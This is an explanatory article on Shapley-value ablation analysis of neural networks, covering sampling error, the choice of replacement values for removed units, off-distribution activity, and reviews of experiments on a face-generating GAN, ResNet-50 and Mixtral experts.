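Storing every ordering's results separately multiplies the memory needed again. The example in msapy's *Getting Started* stores a table with one row per ordering and one column per unit, which takes little memory when each entry is a single number. If each entry were a batch of 32 faces, 1,000 orderings would fill about 3.1 terabytes. A program can instead add each new array to a running total and then discard the array, keeping only the totals and the latest output. The msapy release that introduced arrays also introduced a "lazy approach to save RAM", according to its release notes.

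### How many orderings are enough?

If units never interacted, one ordering would be enough, because each unit would add the same amount wherever it came in the ordering. Most of the example in *Getting Started* has no interactions. Four elements contribute 50, 100, 200 and −30 to a total, with a little random noise, and after 1,000 orderings the estimates are all within 0.5 of the true values. This checks the program's arithmetic, but it is little evidence about sampling error in a network with strong interactions.

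Sampling error comes from units whose contribution depends on which others are already present. In the three-pixel example, a adds either 2 or 1 to the third pixel, so a sample in which a came first too often would give it too much credit. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average is likely to stray. Suppose that every marginal contribution lies within an interval of width R. For one unit and one output element, the probability that the average over p independent orderings misses the true Shapley value by ε or more is at most

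$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2p\varepsilon^2}{R^2}\right)$$

A set of maps contains n × m such averages. The probability that at least one of them misses is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, even though all the averages come from the same orderings. Requiring that sum to be at most δ and solving for p gives

$$p \geq \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2nm}{\delta}$$

The table shows the result for an allowed error of ε = 0.05R and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, again assuming images of 64 by 64 pixels.

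| What the guarantee covers | Number of values | Orderings needed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter's contribution to one output element | 1 | 738 |
| One score for each of the 1,987 filters | 1,987 | 2,257 |
| Every filter's map for one face | 24.4 million | 4,140 |
| Every filter's map for 32 faces | 781 million | 4,834 |

A complete set of maps for one face holds 12,288 times as many values as a single score per filter, but it needs fewer than twice as many orderings because the number of orderings grows with the logarithm of the number of values. Doubling the width and height of the image would add only about 280 orderings. But 4,140 orderings of 1,987 filters require about 8.2 million runs of the network.

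The guarantee is also too loose to be useful for the many filters that contribute little. If a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, a filter could in principle change it by anything from −1 to 1, so R is 2 and the allowed error is 0.1. All 1,987 contributions to that pixel add up to the difference between the full and null outputs, which is at most 1, so the average contribution is at most about 0.0005, one two-hundredth of the allowed error. Individual filters can contribute much more than the average. The number of orderings needed grows with 1/ε², so reducing the allowed error to 0.0005 would take 40,000 times as many.

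The errors are probably much smaller in practice, since Hoeffding's inequality uses only the widest possible range of changes and most changes may be tiny. Ghorbani and Zou used empirical Bernstein bounds, which account for how much the sampled changes vary. A simpler option is to calculate each entry's standard error by dividing the standard deviation of its changes by the square root of p. At the third pixel of the example, a's changes of 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error after 100 orderings is 0.05. At the other two pixels it is zero. Calculating the standard error requires one more running total per entry, which doubles the storage.

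Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orderings because the values agreed with those from larger samples, and they warn that other networks may need more. With 1,000 orderings, the Hoeffding bound on the error for 1,987 filters and one face would be about 0.1R.

Sampling error in a map can also be hard to recognise by eye. Every pixel in a filter's map is computed from the same orderings, so an unlucky sample can shift a whole group of pixels together, which doesn't look like random speckle. For example, if a filter brightens the mouth only when a certain other filter is present, and the sample contains too many orderings with that other filter before it, the mouth will be too bright in the map. Checking the total won't reveal the error, because the total is correct for any sample of orderings. A user can instead split the orderings into two halves, compute a map from each and see whether the same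 features appear in both.

### Saving runs

Ghorbani and Zou reduced the number of runs in two ways, both designed for a single score. The first, early truncation, uses their finding that a classifier with too many filters removed performs so badly that adding one back makes almost no difference. They counted changes below a certain level of performance as zero without running the network, which made the calculation nearly ten times faster.

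A badly damaged face generator has no equivalent level. Its output may be useless as a face and still change considerably whenever a filter is restored. Leaving the changes before the cut-off out of the average would bias the maps, and they would no longer add up to the full output minus the null output.

The second shortcut is to continue sampling only the filters that could still fall inside or outside the top 100. The algorithm identifies them by keeping an upper and a lower estimate of every filter's value. On SqueezeNet, a classifier with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for ordinary sampling. The two methods gave almost the same values, with an R² of 0.975.

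A contribution map has no single top 100 filters, because the ranking can differ at every pixel. An analyst could rank the filters by their contribution to total brightness, but a filter that brightens one half of a face and darkens the other might score close to zero and drop out of the sampling early. The analyst would then have a poor estimate of its map, even though the filter affects the whole face.

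Ways to reduce computation that do not depend on a ranking are easier to apply to arrays. One is to follow each random ordering with its reverse. If i comes after j in the first ordering, it comes before j in the second, so averaging over the two gives each unit exactly half of its interaction with every other unit. When a network has interactions only between pairs of units, a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values at every pixel. The three-pixel example has only two units, and its two orderings are the reverse of each other. Interactions among three or more units still leave some error.

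Kaufman and colleagues' method of predicting the results of untested combinations would be harder to apply to the face generator. Their model had to predict one number for each combination of damaged genes or neurons, but a model for this task would have to predict 12,288, including for combinations unlike any it had seen. Dixit and colleagues name better sampling of orderings as future work. The msapy package page lists "more estimation methods" as a to-do item, with Ghorbani and Zou's code as an example, but a user who wanted maps from that code would first have to decide which single number should guide the sampling.

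## What should stand in for a removed input or unit?

When an analyst removes a filter from a network, the later layers still need a value in place of its activity. That value may be zero, an average, or the filter's activity on another image. A contribution therefore compares the actual value of an input or unit with a replacement, and a different replacement can change the contribution's size or sign, or reduce it to zero.

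### Correlated inputs

Suppose a model predicts demand for air conditioning from two thermometers that hang side by side. Each reads 1 for hot and −1 for cold. Hot and cold readings are equally common, and the two thermometers agree 90% of the time. The model returns 10 times the first reading and ignores the second. Today both thermometers read 1, so the model returns 10.

To remove a reading, an analyst could replace it with the same fixed baseline every time. The analyst could also draw a replacement from a random day in the background data, whatever the other thermometer shows, or only from days that match the other thermometer's known reading. With this last method, suppose the second thermometer reads 1 and the first reading is removed. The first thermometer reads 1 on 90% of the matching days, so the expected prediction is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

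| Replacement | Neither reading known | Only the first known | Only the second known | Credit for the first | Credit for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of −1 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Independent draws | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Conditional draws give an attribution of 4 to a thermometer that the model ignores. This does not break the dummy-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than the model's code, and in this game knowing the second reading changes the expected prediction. The attribution may suit someone who wants to know which readings carry information about the prediction, but it will mislead someone debugging the model, since changing the second reading never changes the output.

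Independent draws are better for debugging, but they pair a hot reading with a cold one half the time, while real readings disagree only 10% of the time. If the model behaved strangely whenever the thermometers disagreed, that behaviour would affect the credit far too much. A fixed baseline of 0 is also unrealistic, because no thermometer ever reads 0. With a fixed baseline of −1, neither thermometer would get any credit on a cold day when both read −1.

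Biccari and colleagues give a formula for SHAP that uses conditional expectations, which are hard to estimate because every coalition needs its own model of how the unknown features depend on the known ones. DeepExplainer, the routine they used, avoids this problem by comparing the input with background samples whether or not those samples match the known features. This amounts to drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones. Biccari and colleagues removed strongly correlated inputs before training, which should bring the estimates closer to the formula, because the two versions agree when features are independent.

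### Zero, average or borrowed activity

The choices for a removed unit are similar. Zero ablation sets the unit's activity to zero, mean ablation uses its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activity on another input chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its activity on an input that differs from the original only in the detail under study, such as a name in a sentence.

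The three-pixel network shows how much the choice of replacement affects the contributions. Its units have activities a = 2 and b = 1, and its pixels have brightness a, a + b and max(a, b). If each unit has a mean activity of 1 and the analyst uses that as the replacement, the null output is (1, 2, 1). Restoring a then adds (1, 1, 1), whether it is restored before or after b. Restoring b adds nothing, because its activity already equals its mean. The last row of the table uses replacement activities from another input, where a = 3 and b = 2.

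| Replacement | Null output | Map for a | Map for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 1.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| Mean of 1 for each unit | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Activities from another input | (3, 5, 3) | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, 0) |

In the first two rows, unit a brightens every pixel, but in the last row it darkens every pixel, even though the network and its input are the same in all three. All three pairs of maps satisfy completeness, so an analyst cannot use that property to choose between them.

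The maps differ because zero ablation removes all of a unit's activity, while mean ablation removes only the activity's deviation from its average, a distinction drawn in an appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025). If a filter in the face generator drew the same oval outline on every face, zero ablation would give it a map of the outline, and mean ablation would give it an almost blank map. The mean-ablation map also depends on which faces are averaged. A filter that draws teeth has a high average over smiling faces, so using that average would give the filter little credit for a smile. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) presents this dependence as an advantage in language models, because an analyst can average over sentences that share the same grammar and so leave general grammar processing out of the comparison.

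Dixit and colleagues set removed neurons and filters to zero, whereas Ghorbani and Zou used averages. Their values would therefore not be directly comparable, even on the same network.

### How much the choice matters in language models

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a unit can do harm in two ways. It deletes the unit's information about the input. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive conflicting signals. To reduce spoofing, they replace the unit with the constant that does the least damage on average. Like zero or the mean, this constant contains no information about the particular input, so they attribute any extra damage from the other replacements to spoofing.

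They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For each attention head and each multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, the two main kinds of component in such a model, they measured how much ablating it changed the model's predictions.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
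|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activity from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing the median component came from the inserted zero rather than the loss of information. The best constant is harder to use in MSA because it depends on which other units are missing. An analyst would have to search again for every coalition or accept a constant that is best only when the unit is removed alone. The search also needs a single number that measures damage, and for a generated face the analyst would have to invent one.

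A later experiment found much closer agreement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that five language models used for each of six tasks, then removed each set and measured accuracy on every task. Across 180 combinations of model and tasks, the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation were correlated at 0.97. The average losses were also similar, at 56% of the original accuracy for zero ablation and 59% for mean ablation, after subtracting the loss from removing the same number of random components. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was lower, at 0.80 or 0.86 depending on how the researchers chose the neurons.

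These results are compatible. Li and Subramani removed whole groups of important components and counted wrong answers, and two replacements that both badly damage a model will look alike on that measure. Li and Janson removed one component at a time and measured every shift in the predictions. A contribution map is closer to Li and Janson's measurement because it records small changes and their signs, so similar accuracy under two replacements is little evidence that their maps would agree.

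Activity borrowed from another input can also do more than remove a unit. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applied counterfactual, mean and zero ablation to the most important 0.1% of neurons for each type of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy the most. The researchers expected this because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer instead of only depriving it of information. Ablating the language neurons this way lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on other tasks. The contrast between tasks is convincing, but the 19.6 points include the effect of misleading the model.

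### States the network never meets

Zero or the mean may be an unusual value for a unit. For example, if a filter has an activity of 10 for faces with glasses and 0 for all others, and a tenth of the faces wear glasses, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Borrowed activity avoids this problem because every value comes from a real run, but values that are ordinary on their own can still form a combination that never occurs.

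Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose the activities of two units always fall inside a circle of radius r centred at the origin, and are (r, 0) on one input and (0, r) on another. Combining the first unit's activity on the first input with the second unit's activity on the second gives (r, r), which is √2 r from the centre and so outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes, because every unit can vary independently of the rest only in such a box.

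Replacing many units can take the network much further outside its normal range. If the normal states of n units lie in a ball of radius r instead of a circle, taking each unit's activity from a different input could put the state √n times r from the centre. For 1,987 filters, that is about 45 times the normal radius, although real activities are unlikely to reach this worst case. Taking every replacement from the same input would keep the distance to at most √2 r. The null output would then be another real face if the removed units carry all the information about the image, but coalitions with only some units replaced would still be mixtures of two faces.

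Grant and colleagues call an unusual state harmless if it does not affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network does not use on ordinary inputs. A pernicious state can produce exactly the result an analyst expected, but through those unused pathways.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A planted unit stays inactive until the activity in its layer goes further in some direction than it did on any of the test sentences, so the models answer those sentences as before. They then replaced activity at one position in the network to flip an answer, for example from "he" to "she" after a sentence about a king. They ran each intervention with the pathways on and off to see which successes depended on a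 planted pathway.

Activity far from what the model normally produces did not work as a warning sign of these false successes. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest normal activity identified them with a score between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing. The interventions that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to normal activity than the others.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen stopped the intervention from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. The low figures are encouraging, but the method did not reliably find planted pathways whose neurons each stayed within their normal range. The interventions also changed the network in only one place,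 whereas a typical coalition in the face generator sets hundreds of filters to zero, so the rate may not be as low there.

### When the rest of the network adjusts

Ablating one part of a model changes how the remaining parts behave. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off at random during training and might be expected to teach a network to cope with missing parts. The paper also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next token. If an ablation weakens that token and the late layers then lower its score by less, the final score will fall by less than the removed layer had added.

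Normalisation can offset the removal of a component even if no other unit has learned to compensate. Language models repeatedly rescale the running total of their components' outputs to a standard size, so removing one component gives the others more weight. Suppose the other components add up to (3, 0), a head adds (1, 3), and the model divides the total by its length and uses the first number of the result as a logit. With the head, the total is (4, 3), its length is 5 and the logit is 0.8. Without the head, the total is (3, 0), its length is 3 and the logit rises to 1, even though the head's own contribution to the first number was positive.

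*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same reversal in Pythia-160M. Zeroing a head in the last attention layer, where only the rescaling could compensate, could strengthen the answer that head had supported. Across many layers, rescaling offset an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head had its largest effects.

Removing a unit is also complicated in models with experts, because a router decides which experts handle each token and how much weight each gets. Mixtral uses two of the eight experts in a layer for each token. Suppose the router gives the best three experts for a token scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, and their outputs are 10, 5 and 8. The model keeps the top two, rescales their scores to 0.6 and 0.4, and returns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. An analyst could remove the top expert in any of these ways.

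| What happens when the top expert is removed | New output | Apparent contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Its share is left empty | 2 | 6 |
| The other chosen expert gets all the weight | 5 | 3 |
| The router picks the next-best expert as well | 6 | 2 |

Dixit and colleagues describe their method as "excluding the contribution of the targeted expert during computation", which could fit any row. The rows also differ more as more experts are removed. When only one expert is left in a layer, a router limited to the remaining experts sends it every token, including those it would never normally handle. When none is left, there is no weight to redistribute, and the analyst has to decide what the layer returns.

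### What averaging over coalitions gains and costs

Compensation is the best argument for Shapley averaging, which credits units that look dispensable when ablated alone. Other units look essential until a second unit is also removed. In animals, damage to one brain region can disrupt a behaviour and damage to a second can restore it, which neuroscientists call the Sprague effect. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* reports several such pairs among the connections of its small game-playing network, including the two that explained the puzzle of neuron 0.

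But a method can find redundancy without showing what each unit did in the intact network. Suppose a main unit produces an output of 1, and a backup produces the same output only when the main unit is missing. Single ablations give each unit 0, and MSA gives each 0.5. Neither result shows that the main unit produced all of the intact network's output. A Shapley value describes what a unit would add in many possible networks, so a backup that is never active on ordinary inputs can receive half the credit for a feature in the image.

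The other objection is that most of those networks are unnatural, yet badly damaged ones count for as much as nearly intact ones. In the face generator, for example, each of the three filters in the last layer produces one colour channel, according to Dixit and colleagues. When the red filter is set to zero, the red channel is uniform whatever the earlier filters do. Each earlier filter returns before the red one in half of all orderings, and in those it contributes nothing to the red channel. Its map in red is therefore half as strong as its average effect in networks that can produce red.

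An analyst interested only in the network's normal use could average over coalitions that keep at least 90% of the filters. This would avoid the strangest states, but the maps would no longer add up to the full output minus the null output, and the analyst would miss groups of backup filters larger than a tenth of the network. Reporting the single-ablation map beside the Shapley map takes less computation and is more informative. Neither redundancy nor damaged coalitions can have had much net effect where the two maps agree, so the pixels that need a closer look are those where they differ.

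### The causal claim that is left

Ablation is an intervention, so unlike a correlation between activity and output, it shows a causal effect, but only of the intervention that the code actually performed. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that was supposed to zero single attention heads in GPT-2 small. It zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its 12 heads, so each "ablation" removed a little of every head. On a task of continuing a repeated list of four words, the effects from this program had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. Checking the total would not catch the same mistake in an MSA calculation.

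A real effect on a task does not show that a unit specialises in it. Huang picked the five heads whose removal most harmed performance on the copying task and confirmed the harm on new examples. To test for specialisation, he compared this with the harm to performance on arithmetic problems. About 8% of random groups of five heads showed at least as large a gap between the tasks, and in a larger rerun about 27% did. Huang ranks causal claims from correlation at the bottom to a mechanistic role at the top. He places his result in the middle, as an intervention effect, which is also where Shapley Modes belong.

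The effect of removing a unit also doesn't reveal how the unit works. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes how Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Some transistors seemed specific to one video game, because only that game failed to start without them. Jonas and Kording called such findings "grossly misleading", since a transistor performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with any particular game. Averaging over coalitions would divide credit for the game more fairly among the transistors, but it still wouldn't show what operation each one performs.

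Different sets of parts can also support the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits (small subnetworks that can perform a task) from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those extracted with rare words generally worked on common words, and vice versa. A generator may therefore still draw two kinds of face by the same method even if different units are credited for each.

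For one filter in the face generator, a map shows how much each pixel of these 32 faces changes when the filter's output is set to zero, averaged over random orderings in which other filters are also at zero. Saying that the filter "draws the eyes" claims more than the map supports, because it implies that the filter does so in the intact network, on other faces and by some identifiable operation. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that MSA shows what each unit does but not how it does it. Because the result depends on the replacement and on the damaged coalitions, even a description of what a unit does needs to state the intervention.

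## What have the experiments with these maps found?

A small group of researchers ran the experiments that computed full contribution maps with MSA. Fakhar and colleagues published the first, on time series, in 2024. All five also worked on the 2025 study of generated faces by Dixit and colleagues, and no other group appears to have published a replication of it. Other groups have studied image generators and language models with different methods, and their results support some of the findings more than others.

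### Activity and contribution in a time series

The sine-wave experiment with tanh, in which contributions no longer matched the waves, was an extreme case. The 30 waves had five amplitudes, from 0.2 to 1.8, and six frequencies, and all started in phase. If Fakhar and colleagues paired every amplitude with every frequency, the typical size of the sum was about 8.7. The tanh of any number above 3 exceeds 0.995, so the neuron's output was close to 1 or −1 most of the time. Removing one wave from the full set would usually have barely changed the output, so much of the credit must have come from coalitions with only a few waves. A neuron whose output stayed near the middle of its range would distort the contributions less.

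Their main experiment used an echo state network, a recurrent network whose hidden units keep their random connections while linear regression trains only the output layer. It had 36 hidden units and was trained on 2,500 steps of the Mackey–Glass series, a chaotic signal often used to test forecasting models. After training, each prediction was fed back into the hidden units to produce the next one. The mean squared error was 0.0049, or a typical error of about 0.07.

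Node 32 made large contributions even though its activity stayed low, between −0.0003 and 0.007. Across the 36 units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from negative to positive. The units with the most negative, the most positive and the closest to zero correlations had very similar activity, so recordings alone would not have shown how differently they contributed.

Part of this result has a simple explanation. The network's output is a weighted sum of its units' activities:

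$$y(t) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i(t) + c$$

Here x_i(t) is the activity of unit i at time t, w_i is its weight in the output layer, and c is a constant from the network's fixed input. Apart from c, the products w_i x_i(t) divide the output among the units at every time step, without any ablation. Each product's correlation with its unit's activity is 1 if the weight is positive and −1 if it is negative. A large weight can therefore make a barely active unit important, and a negative weight can reverse the sign, without any interaction between units. Multiplying by a fixed weight cannot produce the correlations near zero, so they must have another explanation.

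Fakhar and colleagues compared three units with different weights. Node 22, which had the largest weight, had a small range of activity and a wide range of contributions. Node 12, which had the smallest weight, showed the opposite, and the unit with the median weight fell in between. This pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. The researchers attribute the difference between activity and contribution to interactions, since removing one unit changes the activity of the others. Comparing every unit's map with the product of its weight and activity, w_i x_i(t), would have shown how much of the difference comes from interactions and how much from the weights.

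The feedback also makes the maps harder to interpret. Removing a unit changes one prediction, which changes the next, and a chaotic signal amplifies small differences. The damaged network might produce an equally good series that is out of step with the original. For example, if the original network outputs sin t and the damaged one outputs the same wave half a cycle later, the difference is 2 sin t, so the missing unit would appear to contribute twice the whole signal. Retraining the output layer after each ablation, as the researchers did, may limit this drift.

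Activity and contribution also differed in a second network, which had 100 units and produced sine waves at a requested frequency. The wave's exact timing doesn't matter in that task, so a shifted wave would be correct but would still produce large contributions.

Fakhar and colleagues expected the link between activity and contribution to weaken with each layer of a deep network until it levelled off. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared the two in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. They estimated each unit's contribution to the highest logit from gradients instead of ablations. At every layer they examined, fewer channels (the outputs of individual filters) made large contributions than had high activity. An active channel could also lower the logit, but activities in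 this network are never negative, so this cannot be seen from activity alone.

These results support the distinction between activity and contribution in a much larger network, but they do not directly test the prediction about depth. Melander and colleagues report that in later layers, contributions became sparser and a channel's positive and negative effects became less correlated. Neither finding shows how the correlation between activity and contribution changes with depth.

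The researchers tested whether contributions are a better guide than activity to what the network needs. To find groups of channels that act together, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image's contributions with a few recurring patterns. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with the "black widow" class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, they could disable a class by removing fewer channels when they used groups based on contributions rather than activity.

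Melander and colleagues call these groups "contribution modes", a name easily confused with Shapley Modes. A Shapley Mode is one unit's contribution to the whole output, while a contribution mode is a group of channels that affect one number. The researchers chose a single target because a value for every logit would have made the array too large to decompose. With 2,048 channels, 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, it would hold about 102 billion values.

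### Groups of filters in generated faces

Dixit and colleagues extended the method from time series to images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes pictures and a second network learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator is trained to make pictures that are harder for the second network to tell apart from photographs.

The face generator has 1,987 filters, which equals 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 3. Generators of this kind often halve the number of filters from one layer to the next, so this may be its layout. If so, more than half of the filters are in the first layer, which usually works on a very coarse grid covering the whole face.

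Dixit and colleagues do not state the height and width of the faces or how many orderings they sampled for this network. Without the number of orderings, readers cannot estimate how much of a map is sampling error.

The maps consist of one picture for each of the 1,987 filters and each of the 32 faces, or 63,584 pictures. That is too many to inspect one by one, so the researchers grouped filters with similar maps. They measured the correlation between the maps of each pair of filters, almost 2 million pairs in all, and used the Louvain algorithm to divide the filters into communities. The algorithm treats each filter as a point in a network and the similarity between two filters as the strength of the link between them. It starts with every filter in its own community and moves filters one at a time to a neighbouring community whenever this strengthens the links inside communities relative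 to what chance would produce. When no move helps, it merges each community into a single point and starts again.

Correlation ignores a map's overall strength. If one filter contributes (4, 0, 1) to three pixels and another contributes (0.4, 0, 0.1), their correlation is 1, although the first is ten times as strong. If one filter brightens the mouth and another darkens it, their correlation is negative and they may end up in different groups, even though both affect the mouth. Louvain can also find communities in a network with no real group structure, and its result can depend on the order in which it visits the points. Filters grouped by similar maps are therefore worth testing together, but the grouping doesn't show that the generator uses them together.

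Dixit and colleagues tested them together by removing groups and generating the faces again. They link some of the groups to hair, teeth and eyes. The evidence for these links is mostly pictures, which can show a striking change in a face but do not measure how much hair disappeared or how much the rest of the face changed. A few pictures also cannot show whether removing a random group of the same size from the same layers would have a similar effect.

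In an older study, *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues showed how to measure such effects. They used a separate model to label every pixel of a generated scene with classes such as tree, table or sofa. They then enlarged each unit's activity map to the size of the image, kept only the most active regions and compared these with the labels. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewpoint.

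A match does not prove that a unit causes the object, so Bau and colleagues also intervened. They forced sets of units off by setting them to zero and on by setting them to a constant chosen for each class. The average causal effect of a set U on an object class c is

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

Here s_c marks the pixels that belong to class c, and the averages run over images and locations. If trees covered 25% of the image with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect would be 0.20. Bau and colleagues then divide this effect by the share of the image the class normally covers, so that rare objects can be compared with common ones. If trees normally cover 10% of the image, the result is 2.

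Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers searched for sets of units with a strong combined effect. In a generator of church scenes, removing larger sets of tree units removed more of the trees while the buildings remained. This result is stronger evidence than a set of example pictures because it measures the intended change across many images.

The causal effect reduces each change to one number per class, so it would not register a change in the colour of the trees if the labelling model still labelled them as trees, whereas a contribution map would show the new colour. The two methods could be combined for the face generator by using a model that labels hair, teeth and eyes to measure what share of each filter's contribution falls on each feature.

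Dixit and colleagues also report that the generator reverses the usual order in a classifier, where early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to whole objects. Bau and colleagues had already found much the same reversal in a generator with 14 internal convolutional layers. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects or their parts, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. The first layer did not fit this pattern, because all but two of its units, which were biased towards the ceiling of a room, did not correspond well to any class of object.

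The general order is one of the better-supported findings, because the two studies found it with different methods and generators. The specific groups for hair, teeth and eyes lack this independent support.

### Digits and experts: scores instead of outputs

The other two case studies use MSA to explain how well a network performs, so their results are not maps of the network's output. In the first, Dixit and colleagues measured how much each neuron in a small handwritten-digit classifier contributed to the network's accuracy on each class. This gives every neuron ten values, one per digit.

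They compared networks trained with and without regularisation, which usually means a penalty on large weights. Regularisation concentrated the computation in a few neurons, which they summarised with an index of distributed computation. *Beyond Feature Attribution* (2024), a University of Hamburg master's thesis with the same three case studies, adds that a neuron's importance did not correlate with its weights when the network was trained without regularisation. If this holds in other networks, removing the neurons with the smallest weights would be an unreliable way to compress a network trained without regularisation.

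A neuron's contribution to accuracy can differ greatly from its contribution to a logit. Suppose the correct digit has a logit of 5 and its closest rival has 3. If removing a neuron lowers the correct logit to 3.5, the answer stays the same, so the neuron's marginal contribution to accuracy is zero, but its marginal contribution to the logit is 1.5. The ten values per neuron have the same shape as the classifier's output, but because they measure contributions to accuracy, they cannot show how the neuron changes that output.

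The second case study covers Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts language model. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, and each expert is a player, so the game has 256 players. The targets were scores on tasks, including one that asked for the capitals of countries. Dixit and colleagues report 20 countries in one place and 30 in another.

They describe Mixtral as a model with 56 billion parameters. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, who built the model, report in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) that it has 47 billion, and that each token uses 13 billion. The higher figure probably comes from the model's full name, Mixtral 8x7B, since 8 × 7 = 56. But the experts are only parts of one model. Each has three weight matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 176 million parameters, so all 256 have about 45 billion, and the parts they share have the remaining 2 billion or so. The error doesn't affect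 the contributions, because the players are the same 256 experts with either total.

Dixit and colleagues report that some experts are specific to particular languages. *Beyond Feature Attribution* makes the stronger claim that removing certain units can impair the model's ability to produce a language without affecting its comprehension of that language. This is hard to establish because writing a correct sentence may be harder than understanding one, in which case mild damage of any kind would affect production first. A convincing test would also find units with the opposite effect, or show that removing other experts harms production and comprehension equally.

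Jiang and colleagues found no obvious specialisation by topic when they counted how often the model used each expert. In the three layers they examined, the distribution was very similar for physics and mathematics papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. It differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems. Some of the routing followed the form of the text. For example, the model often sent the indentation in code to the same experts.

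These counts do not contradict Dixit and colleagues, because Jiang and colleagues compared topics, whereas the claim of specialisation concerns languages. How often the model uses an expert is also a poor guide to how much the expert contributes, just as node 32's low activity was a poor guide to its effect on the predicted series.

To check what individual experts do, Dixit and colleagues removed some of them and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Expert 3 in an early layer stands out in their results. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, may have independently identified the same one. They searched several models for experts with extremely large outputs and found only one in Mixtral, expert 3 in layer 1. Its largest output was 5,600, compared with 302 for the next expert. The two results match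 if both papers number layers and experts from zero.

Su and colleagues removed this expert from the base version of Mixtral and tested the model on nine benchmarks. As a control, they removed randomly chosen experts instead and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows the results for three of the benchmarks and the average of all nine.

| Benchmark | Intact model | Without expert 3 in layer 1 | Random removal |
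|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 57.32 | 24.34 | 58.15 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 67.83 | 42.47 | 68.08 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.02 | 75.66 | 85.23 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 |

Removing this one expert, which holds less than 0.4% of the model's parameters, lowered the GSM8K score by 58%. The control shows that the loss comes from this expert in particular. The damage extends beyond mathematics. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing alone would score about 25. The part of the MMLU score above 25 fell by 59%, about the same as the fall on GSM8K, where guessing gains almost nothing.

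Su and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. The expert's large outputs help to create these sinks. Without the expert, the sinks collapse and the model distributes its attention badly. This mechanism is general, so an expert can have a large Shapley value for a mathematics score without doing anything specific to mathematics.

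This independent result supports Dixit and colleagues' finding that some experts are far more important than others. It does not support the claims about particular languages, which Su and colleagues did not test in this comparison.

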